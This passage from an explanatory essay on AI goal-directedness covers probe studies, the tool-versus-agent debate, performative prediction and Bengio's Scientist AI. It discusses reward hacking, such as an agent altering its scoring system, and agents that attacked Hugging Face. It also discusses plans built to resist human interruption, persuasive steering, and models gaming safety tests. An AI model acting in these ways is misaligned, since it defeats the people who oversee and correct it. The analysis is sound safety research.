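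The model did worse on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no clear difference. When it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were toward the key. The researchers suspect it learned from its training text that keys matter in games.

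They then trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity before it began to reason. The probe identified about 70% to 76% of squares correctly and usually placed the model and its goal within a square or two of their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. The researchers conclude that many of the model's errors come from an imprecise internal map of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

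This is suggestive, but some of those matches would happen by chance, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is right. Overall, the model's moves were right on the real grid about 87% of the time and on the reconstructed one 82.5% of the time, so the probe's map did not accurately show what guided the model. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once, so the evidence for a causal role is weaker than it is for look-ahead in the chess network.

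### The objection that goals depend on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, rather than a property of the system.

Some of their examples are weaker objections to MEG than they seem. In one, a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. In another, a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. Every action in these examples leads to the same utility, so MEG is zero, which is correct because the behavior provides no evidence of a goal.

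Their point about precision is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or just anything yellow. Researchers can distinguish between two of these goals by changing the food, much as others moved the coin in CoinRun, but they will always leave some finer distinctions untested.

They also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. But this is weak evidence about agents, since the small networks only sorted points into classes. The experiment also used raw weights, whereas Arghal and colleagues recovered information about maps and planned moves from a model's activity as it ran.

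Defenders of measurement can accept part of the objection. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* holds that whether something is an agent depends on the observer, but how well its behavior can be predicted by assuming it is an agent does not. Two researchers who agree on the possible actions, the goal and the test conditions will calculate the same MEG for a mouse that picks the cheese 90% of the time.

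Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, makes a similar point about abstract objects. Nobody can touch a center of gravity, but it helps predict when something will tip over. He contrasts it with his "lost sock center", the middle of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but probably useless to science. Dennett considers centers of gravity real because they are good abstractions, and defenders of measurement can say the same of goals that predict behavior well.

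This answer holds only for the conditions tested. During a safety test, a reward-seeking model could score as high for "do what the user wants" as a model that really has that goal, and the score would not show which one will behave differently afterward.

Goal-directedness is hard to calculate when agents respond to each other. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable as the number of options grows. Rajcic and Søgaard propose instead watching agents in realistic simulations and recording features such as persistence, without first deciding what the goal is. They acknowledge that a simulation that is realistic today may not stay realistic, because people will keep finding new uses for agents. They do not object to existing measures, as long as researchers state their assumptions and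 use the measures in suitable settings.

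## The proposal to build tools instead of agents

Some people would rather not build AI agents at all, because it is hard to establish what an agent is aiming at. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a well-known early case for this in 2012. He criticized the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a research group working on how to make future AI agents safe, for neglecting what he thought was a safer option: AI that recommends actions and leaves people to take them.

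### Karnofsky's tool

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a republished part of the critique, compares an agent with a tool. Both use a fixed set of data D to calculate which action A would maximize some quantity P. The agent then carries out A, while the tool displays A, its likely effects, and other actions that score well.

His example of a tool is Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and traffic and shows the best one, and the driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Nothing in the program depends on the driver accepting a route, so deceiving the driver would serve no purpose. The program may still make ordinary errors, such as misinterpreting a request and ranking the wrong route first.

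DeepMind's chess classifier could be used as a tool that prints its score for each legal move or as a player that makes the highest-scoring one. Karnofsky believed that nearly all software allows this choice, because programmers can separate the step that calculates from the step that acts. He therefore thought that people should picture AGI as a tool by default, though he was not highly confident that intelligence can always be divided this way.

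Karnofsky answered several objections. Some people expected AGI to come from a program that rewrites itself, which they thought would have to be an agent. He replied that people could run such a program for a set number of rounds and end up with a better tool. Others said that a tool would have to act in order to gather data. He replied that it could recommend what to collect, and that people could stop reviewing particular steps once those steps had proved reliable. Some people might still build agents to gain power. He thought they would be too reckless to use the Institute's safety theories, so the remedy was to stop them from launching unsafe agents.

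The reply about data is a large concession, because a tool gradually turns into an agent if people stop reviewing each step once the tool works.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Institute, answered later that year in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He argued that building a safe tool would require much the same expertise as building a safe agent. Either would need a model of the world, and developers would have to locate the user, and what the user wants, inside that model.

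He also argued that the tool is less simple than it sounds. Karnofsky had sketched a program that goes through every possible action, predicts and scores each outcome, and reports the best action. No program can do that for a large problem. Counting the moves in a given solution to a Rubik's Cube is easy, but researchers took about 30 years to establish that 20 moves are always enough and sometimes necessary. A planner for real-world problems would need shortcuts to decide which plans to consider, so its advice would reflect those shortcuts as well as the user's wishes.

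A tool's advice can also be hard to explain. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a move, but its full reason was a tree of billions of move sequences. A tool might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody might be able to verify that the protein would fold as predicted. Developers could tell the tool to prefer plans that people understand, but then the user's reaction becomes part of what it optimizes. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient dies of despair at this answer. The reply meets the request because the prediction was accurate and the disease is gone at no cost.

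Stuart Armstrong thinks nearly the whole problem lies in the tool's summaries of its plans. In *Tools versus agents*, he points out that an effective plan for a large goal would be a long series of small steps, such as funding a laboratory or emailing a politician, rather than a line that reads "cure all diseases" or "kill everyone". People would depend on the tool's summary to know what the steps would do together. They could spot-check some summaries, but could not judge the rest without understanding the plans. Armstrong also argues that, because a plan fails if people abandon it halfway, a tool that predicts results well will favor plans that people won't want to stop until it is too late.

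Both arguments assume that the tool takes people's reactions into account. Karnofsky wanted a fixed routine with no goal of its own to display the plan. This is a good answer to the worry about deception for driving routes. But a fixed routine can do less to make a plan understandable as plans get more complicated, and developers will be tempted to train the tool on whether its users are satisfied, as they have since done with language models.

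Yudkowsky also denied that tools were the obvious default. Prominent researchers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not proposed them, and most software acts without first showing anyone a list of options, as when a car adjusts its fuel mix or a trading program places orders. He also argued that AI safety needed full-time specialists, who could work out, among other things, what a person's approval of an AI system's suggestion achieves. He admitted that he had made little progress in stating this precisely.

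### Why tools tend to become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that people won't stick with tools, even if tools are safer, because agents will be more valuable and more intelligent.

The argument about value is partly about speed. Let h be the share of a task's time that a person's review takes up, and suppose that everything else becomes k times faster. The whole task then becomes faster by a factor of

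1 / [h + (1 − h)/k]

which can never exceed 1/h. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. Suppose that a program takes nine minutes to produce a plan and a person takes one minute to approve it. At first, dropping the review would save only a tenth of the time. If the program becomes 100 times faster, the total falls from 10 minutes to 1.09, and nearly all of it is the review. Dropping the review would now make the process 12 times faster.

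Review can also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", people and programs play as teams, and at first the people improved on the programs' choices. From about 2007, according to Gwern, wins increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click. To see why, suppose that a fraction e of a program's advice is wrong, and that a reviewer corrects a fraction c of the wrong advice but spoils a fraction s of the good advice. If all mistakes are equally costly, review helps only when

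e × c > (1 − e) × s

Suppose the reviewer catches half of the errors. If 20% of the advice is wrong, review helps as long as the reviewer spoils less than 12.5% of the good advice. If only 1% is wrong, the limit falls to about 0.5%.

Gwern also argues that a system gives better answers when it can choose what to compute and which data to gather. Suppose a classifier has to learn the dose at which a substance becomes toxic, on a scale from 0 to 1. With tests at random doses, it needs on the order of 1,000 results to locate the threshold to within 0.001. If it can choose the doses, it tests the middle of the remaining range each time and needs only 10 results, because ten halvings shrink the range by a factor of 1,024.

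Similar choices include which parts of an image to examine closely, how long to work on a problem and which settings to train with. AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, and became superhuman only after playing against itself and exploring positions that had never appeared in human games. Choice matters even more for a robot arm, because random movements almost never end in a successful grip. The arm would learn very little from a dataset of such movements, but it learns from each attempt when it can try its best guess.

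Much of this is compatible with a tool. A network that examines part of an image more closely affects nothing outside the computer, and AlphaGo practiced on a simulated board. Karnofsky allowed his tool a fixed set of safe actions for collecting data. The argument is much stronger for robotics and laboratory research, where the most useful data often come from acting in the world.

Gwern also points out that Google Maps is less passive than it looks. So many drivers follow its routes that its recommendations change the traffic, which changes the data it uses for later recommendations.

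### Whether an agent can always match a tool

Gwern offers a "trivial proof" that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool: an agent can always refrain from acting and just report its answer. In symbols, let T be the set of policies open to a tool, G the larger set open to an agent, and V(π) the value of policy π. Then

max V(π) over G ≥ max V(π) over T

because every policy in T is also in G.

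The inequality is correct, but it compares the best policies that exist, and training may not find them. Gwern says the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and a long enough horizon to make up for the reward it loses by exploring. Suppose exploring loses 100 units of reward and finds an action that earns 0.1 more than the tool's answer each time. The agent must use that action 1,000 times to break even. If exploring could cause permanent damage, for instance in a power station, the agent might never catch up.

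The proof also assumes that training maximizes V, which is what people care about. In practice, training maximizes a measured score, which makes reward hacking possible, as in this invented example.

| Policy | Open to | Measured score | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a quick answer | Tool and agent | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Report a careful answer | Tool and agent | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Run an experiment, then report | Agent only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
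| Alter the scoring system | Agent only | 1.0 | −10 |

Training for the highest score teaches the tool to give careful answers, which are worth 0.8, and teaches the agent to alter the scoring system, which is worth −10, even though the agent could have done better than the tool by running the experiment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for something like the last row. Under the stated conditions, the proof supports Gwern's claim that agents will be more capable, but it does not show that people will be better off with them.

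### General ability from many services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questions whether general ability requires a general agent. He expects general ability to come from a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task with limited resources. A translation service, for example, might draw on a deep knowledge of history, physics and psychology, but its task ends when it returns the translation. Training it for quality and efficiency would discourage using computing time for anything else.

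One of the services would be developing new services, so together they could eventually do everything that an AGI agent could do. Some services would be agents with narrow assignments. Developers could test each product before releasing it and have competing services criticize one another's proposals. Drexler concludes that developers have little practical reason to build a single agent that does everything and modifies itself.

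Drexler also has an answer to Armstrong's worry about seductive plans. Suppose plan A is worth 10 if the client follows it, but the client accepts it only half the time. Plan B is worth 8, and is so appealing that the client accepts it 90% of the time. An adviser trained to produce results expects 0.5 × 10 = 5 from A and 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 from B, so it recommends B. It would also gain from making its advice more persuasive. Drexler would instead train the adviser on a plan's value given that the client follows it. The adviser would then recommend A, because 10 is more than 8, and would gain nothing from persuasion. However, he expects competition for customers to favor advice that appeals to them, even if it is harmful.

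Drexler acknowledges that services could be dangerous. Criminals could use them, someone could use them to build a dangerous agent, and a group of connected services might start to behave like an agent. He sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and thinks that someone will probably build AGI agents unless others prevent it. In later work, he recommends dividing roles among separate systems and acting in small steps, so that failures do less damage.

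Richard Ngo replied to the report in *Comments on CAIS* (2019), where CAIS stands for "comprehensive AI services". He agrees that services could replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. But he argues that powerful services are hard to make safe, and that weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his reply, for instance, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's theory in mind and revise it as he went, and he doesn't see how separate services could share that work. Long projects would also need a coordinating service that understands the world broadly and plans far ahead, and its owners might give it an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value.

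Language models have strengthened part of this objection. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) argues that Drexler's report gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task, and that it neglected foundation models, which can each be used for many tasks.

### A person who really decides

The safety of a tool depends on the person who decides whether to act on its recommendation. Drexler expects machines to take over fast tactical decisions, such as guiding missiles. He thinks leaders will keep control of strategic decisions because they will have enough time to consider them, but in a nuclear crisis they may have only minutes.

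Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command center south of Moscow. The early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more, and the computer rated the warning at its highest level of reliability. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He knew the system was new, he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He later said he had put the odds of a real attack at about even. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches.

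A simple calculation shows why an alarm like this is probably false even if the detector is excellent. Suppose that the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000. The detector misses one attack in 1,000 and gives a false alarm on one peaceful night in 1,000. These numbers are invented. Over 100 million nights, the expected results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 999 | 1 |
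| No attack | 99,999 | 99,899,001 |

The detector is right on 99.9% of nights, but about 99% of its alarms are false because peaceful nights far outnumber nights with attacks. If a second, independent detector with the same accuracy also gave the alarm, the chance of an attack would rise from 1% to about 91%. If it did not, the chance would fall to about 1 in 100,000.

Petrov had evidence besides the alarm, understood that the system could fail, and was willing to report his own judgment. An officer who only passed on what the computer displayed would have added nothing but delay. But this is one case, and it is famous because it ended well, so it doesn't show how often people in Petrov's position would judge correctly.

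Ordinary businesses make far more decisions this way, often with less scrutiny. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and supplies this score to banks. A lender turned down an applicant after SCHUFA supplied negative information about them, and the applicant asked the agency how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that its customers made the decisions.

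The EU Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the score is too low. The judges also thought there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, because the bank generally couldn't explain a score it had not calculated. The law still permits automated decisions in some circumstances, for instance with the applicant's explicit consent.

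The judges cared about the score's effect on the outcome, which a bank could measure by showing its loan officers the same applications with different scores and seeing how often their decisions changed. Counting how often officers agree with the score would not be enough, since a careful officer might reach the same conclusion independently. If decisions nearly always change with the score, the scoring program is in effect deciding who gets a loan, even though it has no goal and takes no action.

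### How the prediction has fared

Karnofsky once thought that the distinction between tools and agents might explain why many experts were not worried about AI. By 2016, after getting to know the field better, he no longer believed this.

Karnofsky's prediction looked better once chatbots became popular. ChatGPT could discuss almost anything, and early versions left nearly all actions to users. One participant in the online discussion *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (2023) credited Karnofsky with anticipating such systems, but thought Gwern was ultimately being proved right because developers were turning them into agents as fast as they could. Another noted that chatbots usually understood what people meant by their instructions. Researchers at the Institute had expected it to be extremely difficult to give a general system even a common-sense goal, such as filling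 a cauldron without flooding the room.

Developers have since moved toward agents. Aguirre reports that the major companies informally called 2025 the "year of the agent". That January, OpenAI released Operator, which used a web browser on the user's behalf, and in February Anthropic released Claude Code, which writes and runs software. Agents' success rate on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index has since risen sharply. Alphabet owns both Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, and Waymo, whose cars drive passengers to their destination.

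Karnofsky was right that developers can separate calculating from acting. But developers can also add the acting step back later, and for language models an ordinary scaffold was enough to do so.

Specialized tools have succeeded too. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a machine-learning model alongside its physics-based one in its daily operations. The developers of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In both cases the prediction is useful in itself, and people can check it against observations or experiments. These successes fit Aguirre's claim that some of the most capable AI systems are narrow. They are weaker evidence for Karnofsky's prediction, which was about general systems.

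In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that events are bearing out his account. He thinks that systems made of many components have become dominant, and that "agentic" products mostly organize work on particular tasks and don't pursue goals autonomously. This describes many products fairly, but it fits the Hugging Face attack badly, because those agents also had a bounded task. In her talk *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, Helen Toner lists whether AI systems will remain tools among the field's main disagreements.

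### Avoiding the triple combination

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* revives the proposal with a different criterion. Aguirre would prohibit systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the highest human level, and permit most others. Karnofsky expected tools to be the default, whereas Aguirre thinks companies are racing toward agents and governments will have to stop them.

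The chapter *Engineering the future* gives examples of systems with only one of these properties. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo is highly capable. Systems with two are more useful but riskier, and would need careful management. "Tool AI" in this sense is broader than Karnofsky's version, since it includes some systems that act on their own. It also includes groups of components that are highly general and capable together, as long as people can monitor and control the whole.

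To enforce the limit, Aguirre wants governments to track and cap the computing power that developers use to train and run models. He considers this practical because only a few companies make the specialized chips, and they could build security features into them. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, while developers of more limited systems would not be. He would also require developers of a system that acts on its own to state the probability that it will exceed its limits and justify that number, preferably with a mathematical proof.

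Gwern objects that if agents are more valuable, each company or country gains by building them while the others hold back. Ngo similarly argued against Drexler that people are generally bad at global coordination and shouldn't rely on it to prevent dangerous agents. Control over chips makes cheating harder, but a cap on computing doesn't measure any of the three properties directly. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, after five years a developer within the cap could build a system that would once have needed 32 times as much computing. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, which would place a growing burden on permitted tools.

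Autonomy is also easy to add after a model's release. A developer could sell a general, highly capable model as a tool, and a customer could connect it to a scaffold the same day. Aguirre recognizes a similar problem with models that anyone can download and modify, since users can remove the safeguards. He wants strong restrictions on releasing powerful ones. A company could also keep a system's official autonomy low by having an employee approve every action. Aguirre would require people to be "deeply and centrally involved", but a regulator would need a way to distinguish real involvement from formal approval, as in the SCHUFA case. Mathematical proofs would help only with properties that can be defined exactly, and they currently work for short programs and simple properties.

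Aguirre accepts that delaying AGI would mean some cures take longer, but argues that people can still enjoy its benefits later, whereas a catastrophe might be irreversible. This is a strong argument if the risk is large, though not everyone who is ill today would live to benefit. He also concedes that powerful tools would bring serious dangers, including weapons, mass manipulation and the concentration of power, and says only that these dangers are "probably" manageable.

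Limiting an AI system's autonomy does not remove its goals. An agent that must wait for permission can still choose proposals that steer people toward an outcome, as Armstrong feared. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI addresses goal-directedness itself, because it is designed as a predictor without goals.

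## Scientist AI, a design for a predictor without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes to avoid the dangers of agents by building a system that only estimates probabilities. But people act on probabilities, so its estimates can change the events it predicts. Some training methods would reward the system for doing this.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Suppose an AI system publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If the forecast is 50% or more, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the bank has a 95% chance of failing. Otherwise it has a 10% chance. Either 95% or 10% would then be a correct forecast once published.

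The 95% forecast scores better than the 10% forecast. A common penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. When the forecast equals the true probability p, the expected penalty is p(1 − p), which is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the 95% forecast and 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 for the 10% forecast. Training that rewarded the system for the accuracy of its published forecasts would therefore favor causing the run, simply because a bank that is almost certain to fail is easier to predict.

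*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a lender that thinks an applicant is likely to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also covers predictions that make themselves wrong. Suppose the government would rescue the bank if the forecast probability of failure were 50% or more, so that the bank failed 10% of the time after a high forecast and 95% of the time after a low one. No forecast would then be correct once people had seen it.

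Let θ stand for a model's parameters, D(θ) for the data that result from using the model, and ℓ(z; θ) for its penalty on an example z. Perdomo and colleagues define the performative risk as

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over examples z drawn from D(θ)

Because θ also determines the data, a model can lower this number either by predicting better or by making the data easier to predict. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible PR. It is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data it produces, so retraining on that data would leave it unchanged. Both bank forecasts are stable, but only the 95% forecast is optimal.

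The optimal forecast may not even be honest. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin's chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The only forecast that matches the coin's actual chance is 75%, with an expected penalty of 0.1875. A forecast of 83% raises the actual chance to only 77%, but its expected penalty is lower, at 0.1833, because a more biased coin is easier to predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that this can happen under every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning every rule under which honesty is the single best policy when forecasts don't affect the outcome.

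Ordinary retraining does not look for the optimum. If the first bank forecast is 30%, the new data show a failure rate of 10%, and retraining settles there, whereas a first forecast of 60% leads it to settle on 95%. It never compares the two results. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, call the two mechanisms learning and steering. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods that update a model as data arrive also reaches stable predictions. This is somewhat reassuring, but a stable prediction can still be the one that causes the bank to fail.

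A predictor's good track record does not rule out that it steers outcomes, either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape its data while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

### When training reveals the incentive to steer

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested which training methods lead a system to change its own data. They call an incentive hidden if the system behaves as though the incentive were absent.

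In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is 0. But predicting more than 0.5 for the second number makes the first number exactly 0 at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step. If the first number has a variance of 1, it also removes an expected squared error of 1 from the next step, so a learner that accepted an increase of about 0.25 at every step would have a lower total error. Under ordinary training, which only reduces the current error, learners almost never predicted more than 0.5.

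The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to make their own future easier had lower errors, so the procedure copied them. With large populations, learners often failed the test, even though the penalty had not changed.

The second test was a game in which an agent cooperates or defects in each round. Defecting raises the current round's reward by 0.5 but lowers the next round's by 1. Training counted only the current round's reward, which should have taught the agent to defect. Ordinary training usually did, but population-based training often produced agents that cooperated. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, sometimes produced cooperation too, even without the copying used in population-based training. In three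 of five runs, the agent cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. The agent tended to repeat its last action, so it mostly tried cooperating just after it had cooperated, when rewards were higher. This inflated its estimate of the value of cooperating.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment, so a learner that makes the next step easier helps whichever learner arrives next. This reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly its original level in both tests. The main exception was small populations with frequent copying, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

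The remedy did not work well in a simulated news site where a recommender predicted which article each user would click. Every recommendation increased the user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and the audience faster. At equal accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training only once accuracy passed 60%. The simulation shows that changing the training procedure, without changing the stated objective, can make a system use an opportunity to steer that it would otherwise ignore. It cannot show how strong the effect is on real sites, because Krueger and colleagues built it so that recommendations would change users.

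### Recording who said what

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI. It has a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. It keeps no memory from one question to the next. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for the safety of Scientist AI's central component, the Predictor.

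The researchers who proposed Scientist AI want to prevent implicit agency, which is goal-directed behavior that a system's designers never specified and may not be able to detect from its statements. They think it arises in current language models mainly because the models are trained to imitate human writing and to earn raters' approval.

To deal with imitation, the developers would first convert the training text into labeled records. Direct measurements, the results of running code and proven statements count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record that someone said something, with the source and date. For example, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward would become a record that the Flat Earth Society's website said so in 2025. Bengio and colleagues call this process contextualization.

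The Predictor then has to estimate whether each claim is true. Suppose it gives a claim a probability of 20% before seeing who made it, and that a certain source would make the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. Once the source makes the claim, the probability becomes

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43

The probability rises to 0.69 if a second, independent source of the same quality agrees, but stays at 0.43 if the second source copied the first. An ordinary language model would learn from both cases that people often write this sentence.

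The Explainer, a part of the system, suggests possible causes for each record, one of which must always be that the record's claim is true. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to explain most of what the records say, because a single fact can account for what many people say in different places and languages. The Predictor still learns how people persuade and deceive, but it treats a salesperson's email as something to explain, whereas an ordinary language model learns to continue it.

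### Averaging over theories

The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that follows from a starting assumption and the data. The starting assumption, called the prior, favors simple theories, and the data then raise the weight of theories that predicted them well:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−L) × P(data | theory)

where L is the length of the theory's description in bits. To answer a question, the ideal system averages the answers of all the theories according to their weights.

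Averaging over theories matters for safety when the data leave a danger uncertain. Suppose two equally simple theories fit the data equally well. One implies a 40% chance that a new drug will harm a patient, and the other implies no risk. Their average is 20%. Ordinary training doesn't favor this average over either theory's answer, so it might produce a model that follows the second theory and predicts no risk.

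One of the theories could contain a hidden agent with its own agenda. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that the extra instructions would make such a theory longer, and that adding 10 bits would make it 1,024 times less likely before any data is considered. The theory would probably also predict the data less well. This threat still needs more research, according to the paper.

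Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for such a wide range of questions, so a neural network has to approximate it. Training would minimize a penalty J(Q), where Q is the Predictor. The penalty is zero only when every answer matches the posterior.

### Keeping consequences out of training

The second source of implicit agency is rewarding a Predictor for the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that it must never reward, penalize, rank or select a Predictor because of the actual or predicted effects of its answers. The dataset is fixed before training starts. If the developers later observe an answer's effects, they may add them to the data for a future training run as an ordinary record.

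The rule also covers the choice between saved versions of the Predictor. This matters because in Krueger and colleagues' tests, copying the most successful learners was enough to reveal the incentive to steer. A company that kept whichever version had made the most accurate public forecasts would be applying the same kind of selection by hand.

The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, because it treats publishing an answer as an event like any other. In the bank example, it would estimate a 10% chance that the bank fails if the system publishes 10%, and a 95% chance if the system publishes 95%. A scaffold chooses between these two consistent forecasts using explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with less risk of harm. If no forecast is consistent, the scaffold can publish the one that comes closest. In the rescue example that would be 50%,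 which is still 40 percentage points too high, so it may be better to publish nothing. Another option, from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, is to ask how likely the bank is to fail if nobody sees the answer.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically. The definition requires training to treat a Predictor the same as a version of it in which future events have been relabeled, provided the relabeling changes neither the past nor any prior probability.

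One example involves a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. Any forecast between 25% and 75% that it will move right comes true, because the forecast itself sets the probability. Left and right are interchangeable under the prior, so a Predictor that preserves this symmetry and forecasts 60% at position 3 must forecast 40% at position −3. It cannot steer the marker to position 5, because that would require forecasts above 50% at both positions. But it could steer the marker to 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 where it is.

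The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyze. A real bank is rarely as likely to fail as to survive, so swapping the two outcomes would change the prior. The requirement applies to the training process rather than to each Predictor it produces, since a partly trained Predictor will make lopsided errors by accident.

### When the guardrail withholds an answer

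An honest answer can still be dangerous. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% probability that they would. Before releasing this number, the scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability that the release would cause an outcome the designers have marked as harmful. That probability is 30%, so the scaffold instead returns a symbol meaning "no prediction".

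The rule compares the probability of harm if the system releases the answer, h1, with the probability if it withholds it, h0:

rise = log[h1 / (1 − h1)] − log[h0 / (1 − h0)]

If the probability of harm is 3% with the answer and 1% without it, the log-odds of harm rise by −3.48 + 4.60 ≈ 1.12 with the answer. The system withholds the answer if this rise is at least the threshold the designers chose. It would withhold this answer at a threshold of 1 but not at 1.5.

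Using log-odds makes the rule stricter about risks that start out small. An increase from 50% to 52% also adds two percentage points, but it raises the log-odds by only 0.08, so the answer would pass under either threshold. Designers would have to decide whether they want the rule to be this lenient about harms that are already likely.

Small risks can also add up. Suppose the system releases 100 answers and each raises the log-odds of the same harm by 0.05, far below the threshold. If the effects add, the log-odds rise by 5, enough to take the probability of harm from 1% to 60%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole period of use, but they leave open how to divide that limit among individual answers.

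The rule assumes that not answering is the safe choice. That makes sense when someone asks for a toxin recipe, but a doctor with a patient in danger may need an answer, and such cases would need their own analysis.

### What the safety theorem bounds

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so a Predictor that consistently underestimated a danger would let harmful answers through. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm above the overall limit, compared with releasing nothing. Their theorem bounds the probability that training produces one:

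P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

All possible Predictors can be sorted into bands whose members have nearly the same training penalty. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network's parameters are still random. C is the most that training can multiply that share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The bound holds at every step of training, so it also covers Predictors that are far from the posterior.

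The proof takes only a few lines if C is assumed to be a fixed number. Showing that C and R are small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues offer arguments for this instead of measurements.

They expect R to be small because the harms they consider would require many errors that fit together. In their example, the Predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 healthy users. To allow this, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 crucial messages for each user, or 10,000 in all. If each error occurred in 1% of Predictors, independently of the others, the share that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

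Bengio and colleagues present this figure only as an illustration. It depends heavily on an assumption of independence, which their theorem does not make. Suppose that one Predictor in 1,000 had a single flaw, such as failing to notice harm that builds up slowly, and that this flaw caused all 10,000 errors. R would then be at least one in 1,000. The errors of medical classifiers cluster in a similar way. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their appendix, noting that the rarity argument can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions that the training penalty barely affects.

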